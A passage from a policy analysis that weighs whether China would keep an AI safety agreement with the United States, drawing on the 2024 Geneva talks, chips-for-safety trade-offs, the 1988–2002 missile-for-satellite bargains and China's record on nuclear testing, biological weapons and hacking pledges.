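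Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, expressed the Chinese objection by asking what cooperation on the safety of frontier models would look like while the United States restricts China's access to the computing power behind them. McGuire would answer that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other build nuclear weapons, yet they still signed limits. That is a fair reply to the idea that cooperation requires sharing chips, but it does not answer Salib and Goldstein's objection about permanent second place.

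Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in an article published on 13 September that "certain nations and organizations" could now use AI to find large numbers of software vulnerabilities and carry out complex hacking, and that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He cited the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technologies, and accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hold back innovation elsewhere.

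Chen's article suggests that the fear McGuire wants to create already exists to some degree, while the American lead is well under eighteen months. Beijing has not responded by publicly seeking a treaty to limit American models. Chen called for China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, which sounds more like defence at home than an offer to Washington. McGuire could say that the fear is not yet strong enough, but the article also fits the last row of the table, where a more threatening leader makes catching up more valuable and the follower keeps racing.

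### Cai's paradox

In a May commentary summarised by AI Safety China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argued that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become, unless they adopt shared guardrails. Scholars of international relations call this pattern the security dilemma. One country arms itself to feel safer, its rival feels threatened and arms too, and both end up in more danger.

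McGuire could accept that Beijing would feel less secure, since his strategy depends on it. He would deny that the United States would also become less secure, because he thinks a China with weaker AI could do Americans less harm. Who is right depends largely on how far behind tighter controls would leave China. If China remained six or eight months behind, the United States would face a rival that was nearly as capable, more frightened, and had more reason to release or deploy models before testing them properly. If the American lead grew to two years, Cai's argument would be weaker, at least from Washington's point of view.

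Cai also set out terms on which she thought China could cooperate. Exchanges should be reciprocal and cover things like incident reports and methods of testing models. China would not join compliance systems "defined unilaterally by the US". The agenda should be limited to high-risk subjects, such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command. Governments should not use security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange, and developing countries should have a say.

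Cai is a scholar, and these views are not official policy. They are more forthcoming than the foreign ministry's reply, but they would not limit how capable Chinese models could become. Even on Cai's terms, China and the United States would be agreeing on the easier subjects.

### Refusal on principle and refusal of unequal terms

Beijing might reject any limit on its frontier models on principle, even one that restrained the United States more, or it might reject only unequal limits that kept it in second place. McGuire's account of China's distrust of arms control points to the first possibility, and Lee's question points to the second. Most of what Beijing has said and done in public is consistent with both.

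| Observation | Refusal on principle | Refusal of unequal terms |
|---|---|---|
| Officials and state media attacked the parts of Amodei's essay meant to keep China behind | Fits, since they would want a respectable objection | Fits well |
| The foreign ministry took no position on how a slowdown might work | Fits slightly better, since China could have proposed equal terms | Fits, since Beijing had no official offer to answer |
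| Beijing confirmed a dialogue and an incident channel on 26 September | Fits, since neither limits China's models | Fits, since both are reciprocal |
| Cai asked for reciprocity and rejected rules written by Washington alone | Fits less well, but she does not speak for the government | Fits well |

The confirmation of 26 September, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, shows that Beijing does not refuse every agreement on AI with the United States. Zhao expects cooperation to be most practical on incident notification, uncontrollable AI agents and misuse by criminals or terrorists, and hardest where safety overlaps with competition over chips, computing power and advanced models. The signing condition implies the same order, because an agreement on incidents leaves China as free as before to catch up.

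Washington could test the two explanations by proposing an equal limit on both countries' models, with no new restrictions on chips. American models would reach the limit first, and Chinese models could then catch up. If Beijing turned the offer down, it would be much more likely that it objects to limits on principle. Neither government has publicly made such an offer, and the United States has less reason to make one the further ahead it gets.

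## Trading technology for restraint

Issue linkage means making progress on one matter depend on concessions in another. McGuire thinks Beijing does this with AI by joining safety talks to get chips. But linkage is ordinary diplomacy, and the United States has used it on China. From 1988 Washington offered to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites in return for promises to restrain missile sales. The results are a useful guide to what might happen if Washington traded chips for AI safety commitments.

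### What happened in Geneva

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House said afterwards that the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author has taken part in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, gives a similar account. Mythos is an Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software.

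It is less certain whom each side sent. McGuire and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, both write that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats. Singer writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail and the Chinese wanted the export controls lifted. According to Geopolitechs, some Americans complained privately that the Chinese delegation consisted largely of diplomats and general policy officials.

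These accounts come largely from the American side. McGuire served in the Biden administration, Geopolitechs relies on unnamed people, and Singer names no source. None of them quotes a Chinese participant. The Chinese readout also makes the contrast less clear. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the delegation, but the readout also listed officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. Such officials may know a lot about regulating AI and little about how a frontier model could help someone build a weapon, so American specialists could have been disappointed even though Beijing had sent more than diplomats.

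China may have behaved as it did because it wanted chips. It had reason to want them, and it spent much of its time on the export controls. But a country seeking a trade usually says what it would give in return, and neither government's readout mentions a Chinese offer. Singer writes that a deal of this kind "was rejected in 2024" but does not say who had proposed it.

Alternatively, the foreign ministry may have led the talks because it leads most talks with foreign governments. Its North America department deals with the whole relationship with the United States and would probably have complained about export controls in a meeting on any advanced technology. China also had no counterpart to CAISI, which Washington had recently set up under another name to test models. This would explain the delegation and the complaints without any plan to trade, but not why Beijing left the matter to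 its usual diplomats. If Beijing had badly wanted to discuss extreme risks, it could have brought some of its university researchers.

Chinese officials may also sincerely believe that they cannot discuss safety separately from the controls. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese policy analysts hold this view and find it hard to believe that Washington wants mutual security while it treats China as a rival and restricts its access to computing power. An official with this view would have said much the same things in Geneva as one who wanted chips.

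The foreign ministry explanation requires the fewest assumptions, and it is compatible with either of the others. Geneva is therefore weak evidence for McGuire's claim that Beijing uses safety talks to get technology. It was a single meeting, and most of the people who describe it as a bid for chips were not in a position to know the Chinese delegation's instructions.

### Chips for safety

In a chips-for-safety deal, the United States would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Singer thinks Washington should refuse such a deal. He also considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. He wants narrow talks on how to test models for extreme risks, with limits on what each side reveals. For example, neither government would explain how it tries to get models to disclose sensitive data.

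Singer says little against the trade itself, but the rest of his article suggests an objection. He thinks Chinese institutions have begun to take extreme risks seriously, and that managing those risks is in both countries' interest. If so, the United States would be giving China technology in exchange for restraint that China already had reason to exercise. The trade could even make matters worse, because Beijing would learn to withhold cooperation until Washington offered something for it.

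This reasoning works well for testing methods but much less well for a limit on frontier models. China would gain from better tests whatever happened to chips. A limit could take away its chance to catch up, so it may reasonably want compensation for accepting one.

Offering China chips makes it easier to get China to sign an agreement but harder to get it to comply. In the earlier example of a mutual freeze, China refused because reducing shared risks was worth 4 to it, while a 0.3 chance of catching up was worth 6. If Washington adds chips worth 3 to Chinese businesses, the agreement is worth 7 to China, so China signs.

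Once the chips have arrived, China has gained that 3 whether or not it keeps the freeze, so keeping it is again worth only 4. If the chips have also raised China's chance of catching up to 0.4, the freeze now costs it 8. The cost then exceeds the benefit by 4, compared with 2 before the deal.

Washington could deliver the chips in instalments and stop if China broke the agreement. If China still expected deliveries worth 5, keeping the freeze would be worth 9 to China, so it would comply. But every delivery would leave China with less to lose and more computing power to use in a breach.

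The best argument for the trade is that the controls may be losing their value anyway. Mallaby thinks they have failed. If Chinese companies can smuggle chips, rent them abroad or soon make their own, Washington would give up little by relaxing the controls and might get something in return while Beijing still wants them gone. This argument is weaker if McGuire is right that Washington could close those routes. It also implies that China should be willing to concede less to have the controls removed, because they hinder it less.

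Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, objects to any bargaining over AI safety. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, she argues that the two governments should keep safety talks separate from their economic contest because the risks cross borders. Otherwise, a tariff dispute could stop them from warning each other about a dangerous model. That danger is real under the present arrangements because the officials who negotiate tariffs also run the AI dialogue.

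### What chips China can already buy

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. He did not mention any Chinese safety commitment. The House committee's count of nearly 900,000 AI chips suggests that Washington has approved large sales, although Chinese companies may not have received all of the chips.

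Washington is therefore already trading technology for money, which leaves it with less to offer in exchange for safety commitments. It could promise better chips than the H200, which would help China catch up faster, or threaten to stop the present sales, which would cost Nvidia and the US government revenue. Beijing may also be reluctant to accept limits on its AI development in return for chips that its companies can already buy.

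### Beijing's fear of containment

Many Chinese officials and commentators have the opposite worry from McGuire's, that Washington uses safety talks to hold back Chinese technology. According to The Korea Times, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September talks that safety could become another means of containing China. In July 2026 Xi said that the world must keep AI under human control, but he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". He was probably referring to measures like the US chip controls and blacklists of Chinese companies, since Washington justifies both on national security grounds.

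According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers think Washington has historically sought negotiations and guardrails when its technological lead was small, and relied on pressure and restrictions when its lead was large. The simple model gave a similar result, so Chinese officials could expect Americans to lose interest in an agreement once they are far ahead, even without thinking them unusually dishonest.

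Some of Washington's actions fit this suspicion. A few months after Geneva, it held a meeting of national AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China. A government that mainly wanted to spread good testing methods would have had some reason to invite the country with the second-best models, though Washington may have thought that China had no suitable institute to send or that the Geneva talks had been a waste of time.

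The American charges about distillation raise the same problem from the other side. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The companies included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Beijing called the accusation groundless.

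If the charge is true, it shows that Chinese companies can get some American technology without a safety deal. It would also give Washington a reason to be careful in joint work on testing, since knowing in detail how a model responds to questions might help someone copy it. It is weaker evidence about whether Beijing would keep an AI commitment, because a government can know about a company's conduct without ordering it, and the two governments have no AI agreement that prohibits distillation.

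Twelve days after the charge, Bessent and He Lifeng still agreed to continue the AI dialogue. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the governments could take up distillation at a later meeting, after they had built some trust.

### Missiles for satellite launches, 1988–1994

The missile bargains began after American officials discovered in 1988 that China had secretly sold Saudi Arabia about thirty DF-3 missiles. The missiles could fly 2,650 kilometres, and China had designed them to carry nuclear warheads. That September the US Defence Secretary, Frank Carlucci, went to Beijing to ask for restraint. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a London School of Economics doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with officials from both countries, describes what each side gave. Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount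 leader, offered a vague assurance about future sales. Carlucci told him that Washington was prepared to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites.

The Americans hoped that income from launches would replace income from missiles. China charged $15 million to $30 million for a launch, while the Saudi sale had reportedly brought in close to $3 billion, so it would have taken at least a hundred launches to earn as much. Carlucci declared himself "fully satisfied" even though he had failed to find out which missiles Deng's assurance covered.

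The later bargains concerned the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which seven industrial democracies had set up in 1987. Its members follow voluntary guidelines that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and of the parts and technology for making them. China had no say in the rules and thought them unfair. Chinese officials pointed out that the MTCR did not restrict advanced strike aircraft, which the United States sold in large numbers and which could also deliver nuclear weapons.

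China was then trying to sell two new missiles, the M-9 and the M-11. The M-9's range of 600 kilometres clearly exceeded the MTCR's threshold. China advertised the M-11 as carrying 800 kilograms for 290 kilometres and argued that it fell just below it. The Americans replied that the M-11 would fly further than 300 kilometres with a lighter, 500-kilogram warhead.

In June 1991 the George H. W. Bush administration imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies for supplying M-11 technology to Pakistan, and stopped approving exports of satellites for launch in China. One of the companies, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, also sold those launches. That November the Secretary of State, James Baker, announced in Beijing that China intended to follow the MTCR's guidelines and that this covered both missiles. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that China "may consider observing" them. Washington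 asked for the promise in writing, received a letter in February 1992 and lifted the sanctions on 23 March, according to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2002), a Congressional Research Service report.

For some months China appeared to comply. It cancelled a contract to sell M-9s to Syria, although the Syrians had already made a down payment. In September 1992, Bush announced the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. Washington had promised in a 1982 joint communiqué not to increase the quantity or quality of its arms sales to Taiwan, and Medeiros judges that the F-16 sale broke this promise. Two months after Bush's announcement, according to Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan.

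Beijing denied the delivery. Medeiros thinks the delivery was probably retaliation for the F-16s. Baker later told Medeiros that China's 1991 promise clearly covered the M-9 but probably not the M-11, although he had said otherwise at the time. So China may have kept the exact terms of its promise while making a delivery that Washington thought it had made concessions to prevent.

The second bargain closed this gap. In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions for transfers of M-11 components. In October 1994 China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever range the manufacturer advertised. Washington waived the sanctions on 1 November. According to Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, the two countries signed an agreement in January 1995 that allowed China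 to launch fifteen American-built satellites into high orbits by the end of 2001.

The new wording covered the M-11 but did not mention the means of making missiles. American intelligence reportedly concluded in 1996 that China had given Pakistan blueprints and equipment for a missile factory. The following year the Pentagon confirmed that Pakistan had a facility for producing missiles with a 300-kilometre range. Many of the other allegations in Kan's report come from newspaper stories about leaked intelligence and are harder to assess. But the US intelligence director told Congress publicly that Chinese organisations had increased their help to Pakistan's missile programme in 1999.

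### The promise of 2000 and the rules of 2002

On 21 November 2000, China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. It also promised to publish a list of missile-related goods that companies could export only with a licence. According to *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000), the State Department announced less than an hour later that the United States would, in return, waive sanctions for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran. Washington would also resume processing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets, which it had suspended in February, but it did not promise to approve any of them.

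The same day, eight years after the delivery that Oehler described, Washington formally found that Chinese organisations had sent complete missiles to Pakistan. The waiver removed the penalties that this finding would otherwise have brought. The State Department had said that it needed strong evidence, while critics in Congress accused the Clinton administration of delaying the finding to avoid punishing China.

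American officials were cautious about the new promise. One told Scoblic that "the more specific we can get with China, the better it is", and another said the test would be how Beijing carried it out. In the first months of 2001, according to a newspaper report cited by Kan, a Chinese company sent twelve shipments of missile components to Pakistan. On 1 September President George W. Bush's administration imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation. Although the sanctions named only one company, they blocked satellite exports to China for two years and ended the promised talks on a new launch quota.

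Part of the dispute was about old contracts. In February 2002 Condoleezza Rice, the US National Security Advisor, said that China should stop "grandfathering" (exempting) deals signed before November 2000. Chinese officials had used the same justification in December 1987, when anti-ship missiles reached Iran after China had promised to prevent such transfers. An AI agreement could run into this problem if it had no rules for models that companies had already begun to train or contracts they had already signed.

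In July 2002, *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan, 2002) judged that China had failed to fulfil its promise. China published the export rules on 25 August, twenty-one months after promising them and just before a senior American official arrived to prepare for a presidential summit. The list of controlled goods followed the MTCR's, but the rules omitted its strong presumption against exporting complete missiles. The State Department welcomed the rules but said that questions remained about enforcement.

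### Delay, learning or real change

China gained time. The first sanctions lasted less than nine months and the second a little over fourteen. Meanwhile, Pakistan acquired missiles and then the ability to make them. By the first half of 2001, Chinese companies were helping Pakistan mass-produce short-range missiles, according to an intelligence report that Kan cites. The 2002 rules came too late to prevent this.

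Both governments also learned from the disputes. The 1992 promise referred to guidelines that the two sides interpreted differently. The 1994 statement settled how to measure a missile's range, the 2000 promise covered help in developing missiles, and the 2002 rules gave Chinese companies a published list. Medeiros credits American diplomacy with helping create a group of Chinese arms control specialists, who later helped draft and carry out such commitments.

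China's conduct changed too, though the evidence is mixed. Medeiros found that, after the early 1990s, China stopped exporting complete missiles over the MTCR's threshold, and Chinese companies supplied mainly components and technology, and to fewer countries. Carnegie Endowment's *China's Progress on Proliferation* (2001) said transfers continued in 2000 at a "relatively restrained pace". Kan, however, concluded that Chinese help had become more ambiguous, had enabled countries to make more of their own weapons, and had contributed to missiles with longer ranges.

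These judgements are compatible, because selling fewer missiles and more know-how can be seen as progress or as evasion. A country that buys a factory instead of 34 missiles can keep making more. China largely stopped selling what its promises most clearly covered, but continued to sell some of what they left out. A promise not to release dangerous AI models might similarly leave companies free to sell the training methods behind them.

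The bargains were only part of the reason for the change. After the Cold War, cheap Russian weapons flooded the market, and Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed the poor quality of its Chinese weapons, so Chinese exporters would probably have sold fewer complete missiles anyway. But the satellite launches did help. Medeiros reports that they became more profitable and less risky than most missile deals, which gave companies such as China Great Wall something to lose. The bargains were most effective where they replaced the business China had promised to give up.

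Medeiros concludes that China's policies on weapons exports improved overall between 1980 and 2001 and that American pressure and incentives played a significant part, though their influence was much weaker on missiles than on nuclear exports. The missile bargains therefore give some support to both McGuire and his critics. China showed some restraint in return for the incentives, but less than Washington believed it had secured.

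American officials contributed to the disappointment. Medeiros describes a cycle in which China gave a narrow, private assurance, American officials presented it at home as a broad one, and both governments then accused each other of bad faith. Carlucci and Baker each overstated Chinese assurances in this way. Bessent's confident account of the Shenzhen meeting, which no published text supports, could start the same cycle with AI.

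### When linkage undermines a promise

Years of bargaining led many Chinese officials to see their missile promises as part of the wider relationship with the United States, so a dispute over something else could weaken those promises. The F-16 sale was the clearest case. In 1998, according to a press report that Kan cites, Beijing asked Washington to deny Taiwan missile defences in return for an end to Chinese missile sales to Iran, but the two sides did not agree. In April 2001 China warned that new arms sales to Taiwan could harm cooperation on weapons exports.

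Linkage also made the promises harder to enforce. In August 1993, Washington imposed sanctions to punish what it considered a breach, but Beijing saw them as cancelling the deal. A senior Chinese diplomat noted that China had made its promise in exchange for the lifting of earlier sanctions, and said it had no alternative but to reconsider now that the Americans had brought sanctions back.

A deal that trades chips for safety commitments could fail in the same way. Suppose Washington eased export controls in return for a Chinese promise to test frontier models, then restored some of the controls because it thought a company had skipped the tests. Beijing could say that the deal was over and its companies no longer had to test. The agreement would be more durable if it specified how much chip access China would lose for a particular breach and said that the testing commitment would remain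 in force after that loss.

China also had reason to worry about American reliability. In Medeiros's reading, Washington broke its promise about Taiwan because Bush was behind in the 1992 election and the aircraft factory was in Texas. China's launch business depended on American licences, so it could lose customers if relations deteriorated. Each side would therefore want the other to deliver first. Some Chinese analysts told Geopolitechs that they fear Congress or a new president would overturn an AI agreement after China had made concessions.

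### How chips differ from satellite launches

China promised to limit its missile-related sales to other countries, and in return it received mainly income from satellite launches. The launches did not directly give China what those promises restricted. AI chips are different, because a company can use them to train the models that a safety agreement would limit.

The separation was not perfect in the 1990s either. After three failed launches, two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, gave China information about rocket design without the necessary licences. Zaborsky recounts that the Cox report, from a 1999 congressional inquiry, argued that anything valuable was likely to reach China's military missile programme. But this was help with China's own missiles, which its promises did not limit. With chips, transferring the technology would be the purpose of the deal.

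Launches were also easier to withhold than chips. Washington licensed satellites one at a time, so it could stop approving them at any time, and a satellite that had already flown was of no further use to the launch company. An AI chip works for years after delivery. Rented computing power is closer to a satellite launch. If Washington offered Chinese companies access to American data centres instead of chips, it could cut them off after a breach, although they would keep any model they had already trained and copied home. Beijing would dislike depending on access that Washington could withdraw.

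Whether such a trade works also depends on what China would have to give up. Its missile promises cost it export income but did not restrict its own forces. A rule against releasing models that could help terrorists make weapons would be similar, because China could still develop such models for itself. A limit on how capable Chinese models could become would be a much greater sacrifice. The missile record therefore suggests that offering technology might help with a rule on releases, but it gives little reason for confidence about a limit on capability.

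### Signs that Beijing wants more than technology

China's conduct in the AI talks gives some evidence of its motives, and future sessions should give more.

| What to watch | If Beijing mainly wants technology | If it mainly wants to reduce risk | What it has done so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it sends | Trade officials and diplomats | People who test and secure models | He Lifeng, who handles trade talks, led in September |
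| Steps that help China anyway | It asks for chips in return | It takes them without payment | It accepted the incident channel with no announced easing of controls |
| A new American restriction or accusation | It suspends the talks | It keeps talking about safety | It continued after the distillation charges |
| Wording | It prefers vague terms | It proposes definitions and covers existing projects | Neither government has published a definition of an incident |

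The September agreements are some evidence against McGuire's account. China agreed to the channel and the dialogue even though, according to Greer, export controls were not on the agenda. But China could already buy H200s, and neither agreement required much of it. It might bring up chip exports as soon as Washington asked for a substantial concession.

A harder test would come if Washington tightened chip controls during useful work on testing. Carrying on would show that China valued the work for its own sake. If China walked out, it would be unclear whether it had lost hope of getting chips or sincerely believed that the restrictions had made the safety talks a pretext.

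Washington could tell these motives apart by offering a reassurance that involved no technology, such as a promise not to use anything it learned in joint safety work to decide which Chinese companies to blacklist. A government that feared containment should value that promise, while one that only wanted chips would have little use for it. Washington would then have to keep its word, because if a Chinese company shared its test results and was blacklisted soon afterwards, Beijing would have good reason to stop sharing such results.

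## China's record of keeping international commitments

McGuire's claim that China has a poor record of compliance is based on more than China's missile sales. China has also made promises about nuclear tests, biological weapons, hacking, pollution and trade, and outsiders have measured its compliance with some of them.

### Judging a record

Governments keep most of their international promises. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers who had served in government, argued that this is unsurprising because states help write the treaties they sign. They thought that few governments set out to cheat, and that most breaches come from vague wording or from a government's inability to control its own companies and provinces. They recommended clarifying the rules and helping states carry them out, and expected little from sanctions.

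George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They argued that states comply so often because most treaties require little beyond what states would have done anyway. Suppose a government considers ten treaties, and six require no real change while four require large changes. If it signs only the six and keeps them all, its compliance rate is 100 percent, but that rate doesn't show whether it would comply with the other four. Downs and his colleagues expected agreements that require larger changes to need stronger enforcement.

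Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting currency payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. In 2005, Jana von Stein concluded that much of this difference was due to which governments had chosen to accept the rule, rather than the effect of accepting it.

China's overall compliance rate would therefore be weak evidence of whether it would keep an AI agreement. It is more useful to look at promises that required China to give up something it wanted, and at what happened after a breach. If China stopped once others had clarified the rule or exposed the offenders, that would support Chayes and Chayes, whereas stopping only when it faced a penalty would support Downs and his colleagues. A vague promise also makes it hard to decide what counts as a breach, as the dispute over the M-11 missile showed.

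### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

China carried out its 45th nuclear test on 29 July 1996 and began a moratorium the next day. That September it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions. The treaty is not in force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it, but signatories still have a duty not to defeat its purpose.

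Downs and his colleagues could point out that China kept testing during the negotiations and signed the nuclear test ban only after it had finished. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, thought the ban was a real sacrifice for China, because it gave up the chance to learn things the United States already knew from more than 1,000 tests. In *Social States* (2008), he attributed China's signature largely to concern for its image.

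On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time Washington had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. DiNanno also said that China was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT, but he did not give a yield for the 2020 test.

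His colleague Christopher Yeaw gave details eleven days later. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). He later said the signals were not typical of mining blasts, and that China had refused to let others place seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its test site in Nevada (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026)).

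China called the charge completely groundless and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he accused China, so he was plainly using the charge to justify the planned tests. His motive is a reason to examine his evidence closely, but the charge could still be true.

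On the day of DiNanno's speech, Robert Floyd, head of the organisation that monitors the test ban, said its network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more and had found no event consistent with a nuclear test (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). After Yeaw gave an exact time, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. They were far below 500 tonnes, and he said this data alone could not establish their cause. The coordinates he gave are more than 100 kilometres from the test site.

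The Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR also found a signal from the Lop Nur region. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) reports that NORSAR put the size at 3 to 15 tonnes. Ben Dando, who heads NORSAR's seismology work, told NPR that the wave pattern was consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and was recorded at a single station. He thought it could still have had a natural cause, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

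A bomb can be larger than its seismic signal suggests. DiNanno accused China of decoupling, which means setting off a bomb inside a large underground cavity so that less of its energy reaches the surrounding rock. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academy of Sciences on how much this can reduce the apparent yield. Applying the study's figures to NORSAR's estimate gives the following range.

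| Setting | Reduction in apparent yield | Actual yield, if the signal was a nuclear test |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | None | 3–15 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 60–600 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt | Up to 70 times | Up to 210–1,050 tonnes |

Liang says China tested in granite and other rock at Lop Nur, so the middle row is more relevant than the last. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez consider the area suitable for decoupling because it has a salt lake. They compared satellite pictures of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. But they had only two pictures, and China could have used another part of the site or dug the cavity earlier.

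To hide an explosion of about 1,000 tonnes, China would have had to dig a cavity roughly 20 metres in radius, according to Kitov (2026) in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*. That is about the volume of thirteen Olympic swimming pools.

Kitov also searched the monitoring network's data again with a more sensitive method. In an area slightly larger than France that includes Lop Nur, his software found 30 events over three days, 12 of them on 22 June. Analysts had not checked these detections, but most occurred at times of day that suggested mining or other industrial work.

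His result makes it important to know how Washington arrived at the date of 22 June. If American analysts searched years of recordings for small signals that looked like explosions, they could expect to find some by chance. If intelligence had already pointed to 22 June and they then found a signal at the right time, the match would be much stronger evidence. Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the United States had any evidence beyond the seismic readings.

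A secret test is plausible. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told NPR that China has been expanding the Lop Nur site and would have many reasons to test, such as developing smaller weapons. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published by the German research institute SWP, acknowledges that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but recommends taking the possibility of a violation seriously, partly because Beijing has offered no convincing explanation. Rodgers and Bermudez add that an experiment meant to check a weapon's safety could have accidentally produced a nuclear explosion, as some American safety experiments did.

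China appears to have kept the part of its promise that outsiders can easily check, since no monitor has reported a large Chinese test after 1996. Its compliance is unproven for tests with yields below about 500 tonnes. The treaty allows on-site inspections that could help settle such disputes, but only once it is in force. The United States has since worked on better detection, and on 30 September 2026 it set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to study decoupled blasts (Reuters' *US says it conducted experiment*).

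### Biological weapons and secret evidence

The US government regularly assesses how other countries keep their arms control promises. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024, uses "violation" when the government has decided that a country broke a binding agreement, and "concern" when it has reason to suspect a breach but is unsure of the facts or the law. Most of what it publishes about China falls under "concern."

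China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. The convention bans germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose, and it requires members to destroy any weapons they already have. It has no inspectors. Members exchange annual declarations instead, but many do not send them every year.

The US State Department assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. If so, China broke the Biological Weapons Convention for several years after joining it. The department does not draw that conclusion in its public finding. It says it lacks the information to determine whether China ever eliminated the programme. It also says that research on toxins at Chinese military medical institutions in 2024 raises concern. By contrast, it says that Russia and North Korea are violating the convention now.

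China has submitted a declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention every year since 1989. It has never declared the two sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, where the US State Department believes it once made biological weapons. Its regular filing is therefore weak evidence of whether it has kept its promise not to make or keep such weapons.

China's research on marine toxins is hard to judge even with good information, because the ban on toxin weapons depends on purpose, which outsiders can seldom observe. A laboratory developing a treatment for poisoned soldiers may run the same early experiments as one developing a weapon.

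In April 2025, the department published no new finding on China's nuclear test moratorium, though it remained concerned about secrecy at the test site. DiNanno made his much firmer accusation ten months later, about an event more than five years old. The section on missile exports describes the international guidelines but contains no finding about China. The department covers chemical weapons in a separate document.

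Independent analysts have long complained that the US government does not show its evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the State Department's 2020 report for suggesting that China might have broken its nuclear test moratorium while leaving the details to a classified annex. It also accused the first Trump administration of using the report to justify leaving treaties, and warned that other countries might question the report's conclusion that the United States had met all its own obligations.

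Secret evidence is sometimes sound. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile and published little evidence, but its European allies endorsed the accusation in 2018. However, the United States was wrong when it claimed in 2003 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Readers who can't see the secret annexes should treat the findings on China as a reason for suspicion, but give them less weight than a measurement that others can repeat.

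### The promise to stop commercial hacking

In September 2015, Xi Jinping and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The agreement did not prohibit spying on governments and armies. They set up regular talks and a hotline but no means of verification, so intelligence agencies and private companies that investigate break-ins were left to check compliance.

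One of those companies, FireEye, examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), it reported that the number of successful break-ins it saw from these groups had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. FireEye could count only the break-ins it knew of, mostly at its own clients, and it noted that some groups had become more careful, so part of the drop may be due to groups hiding their break-ins better.

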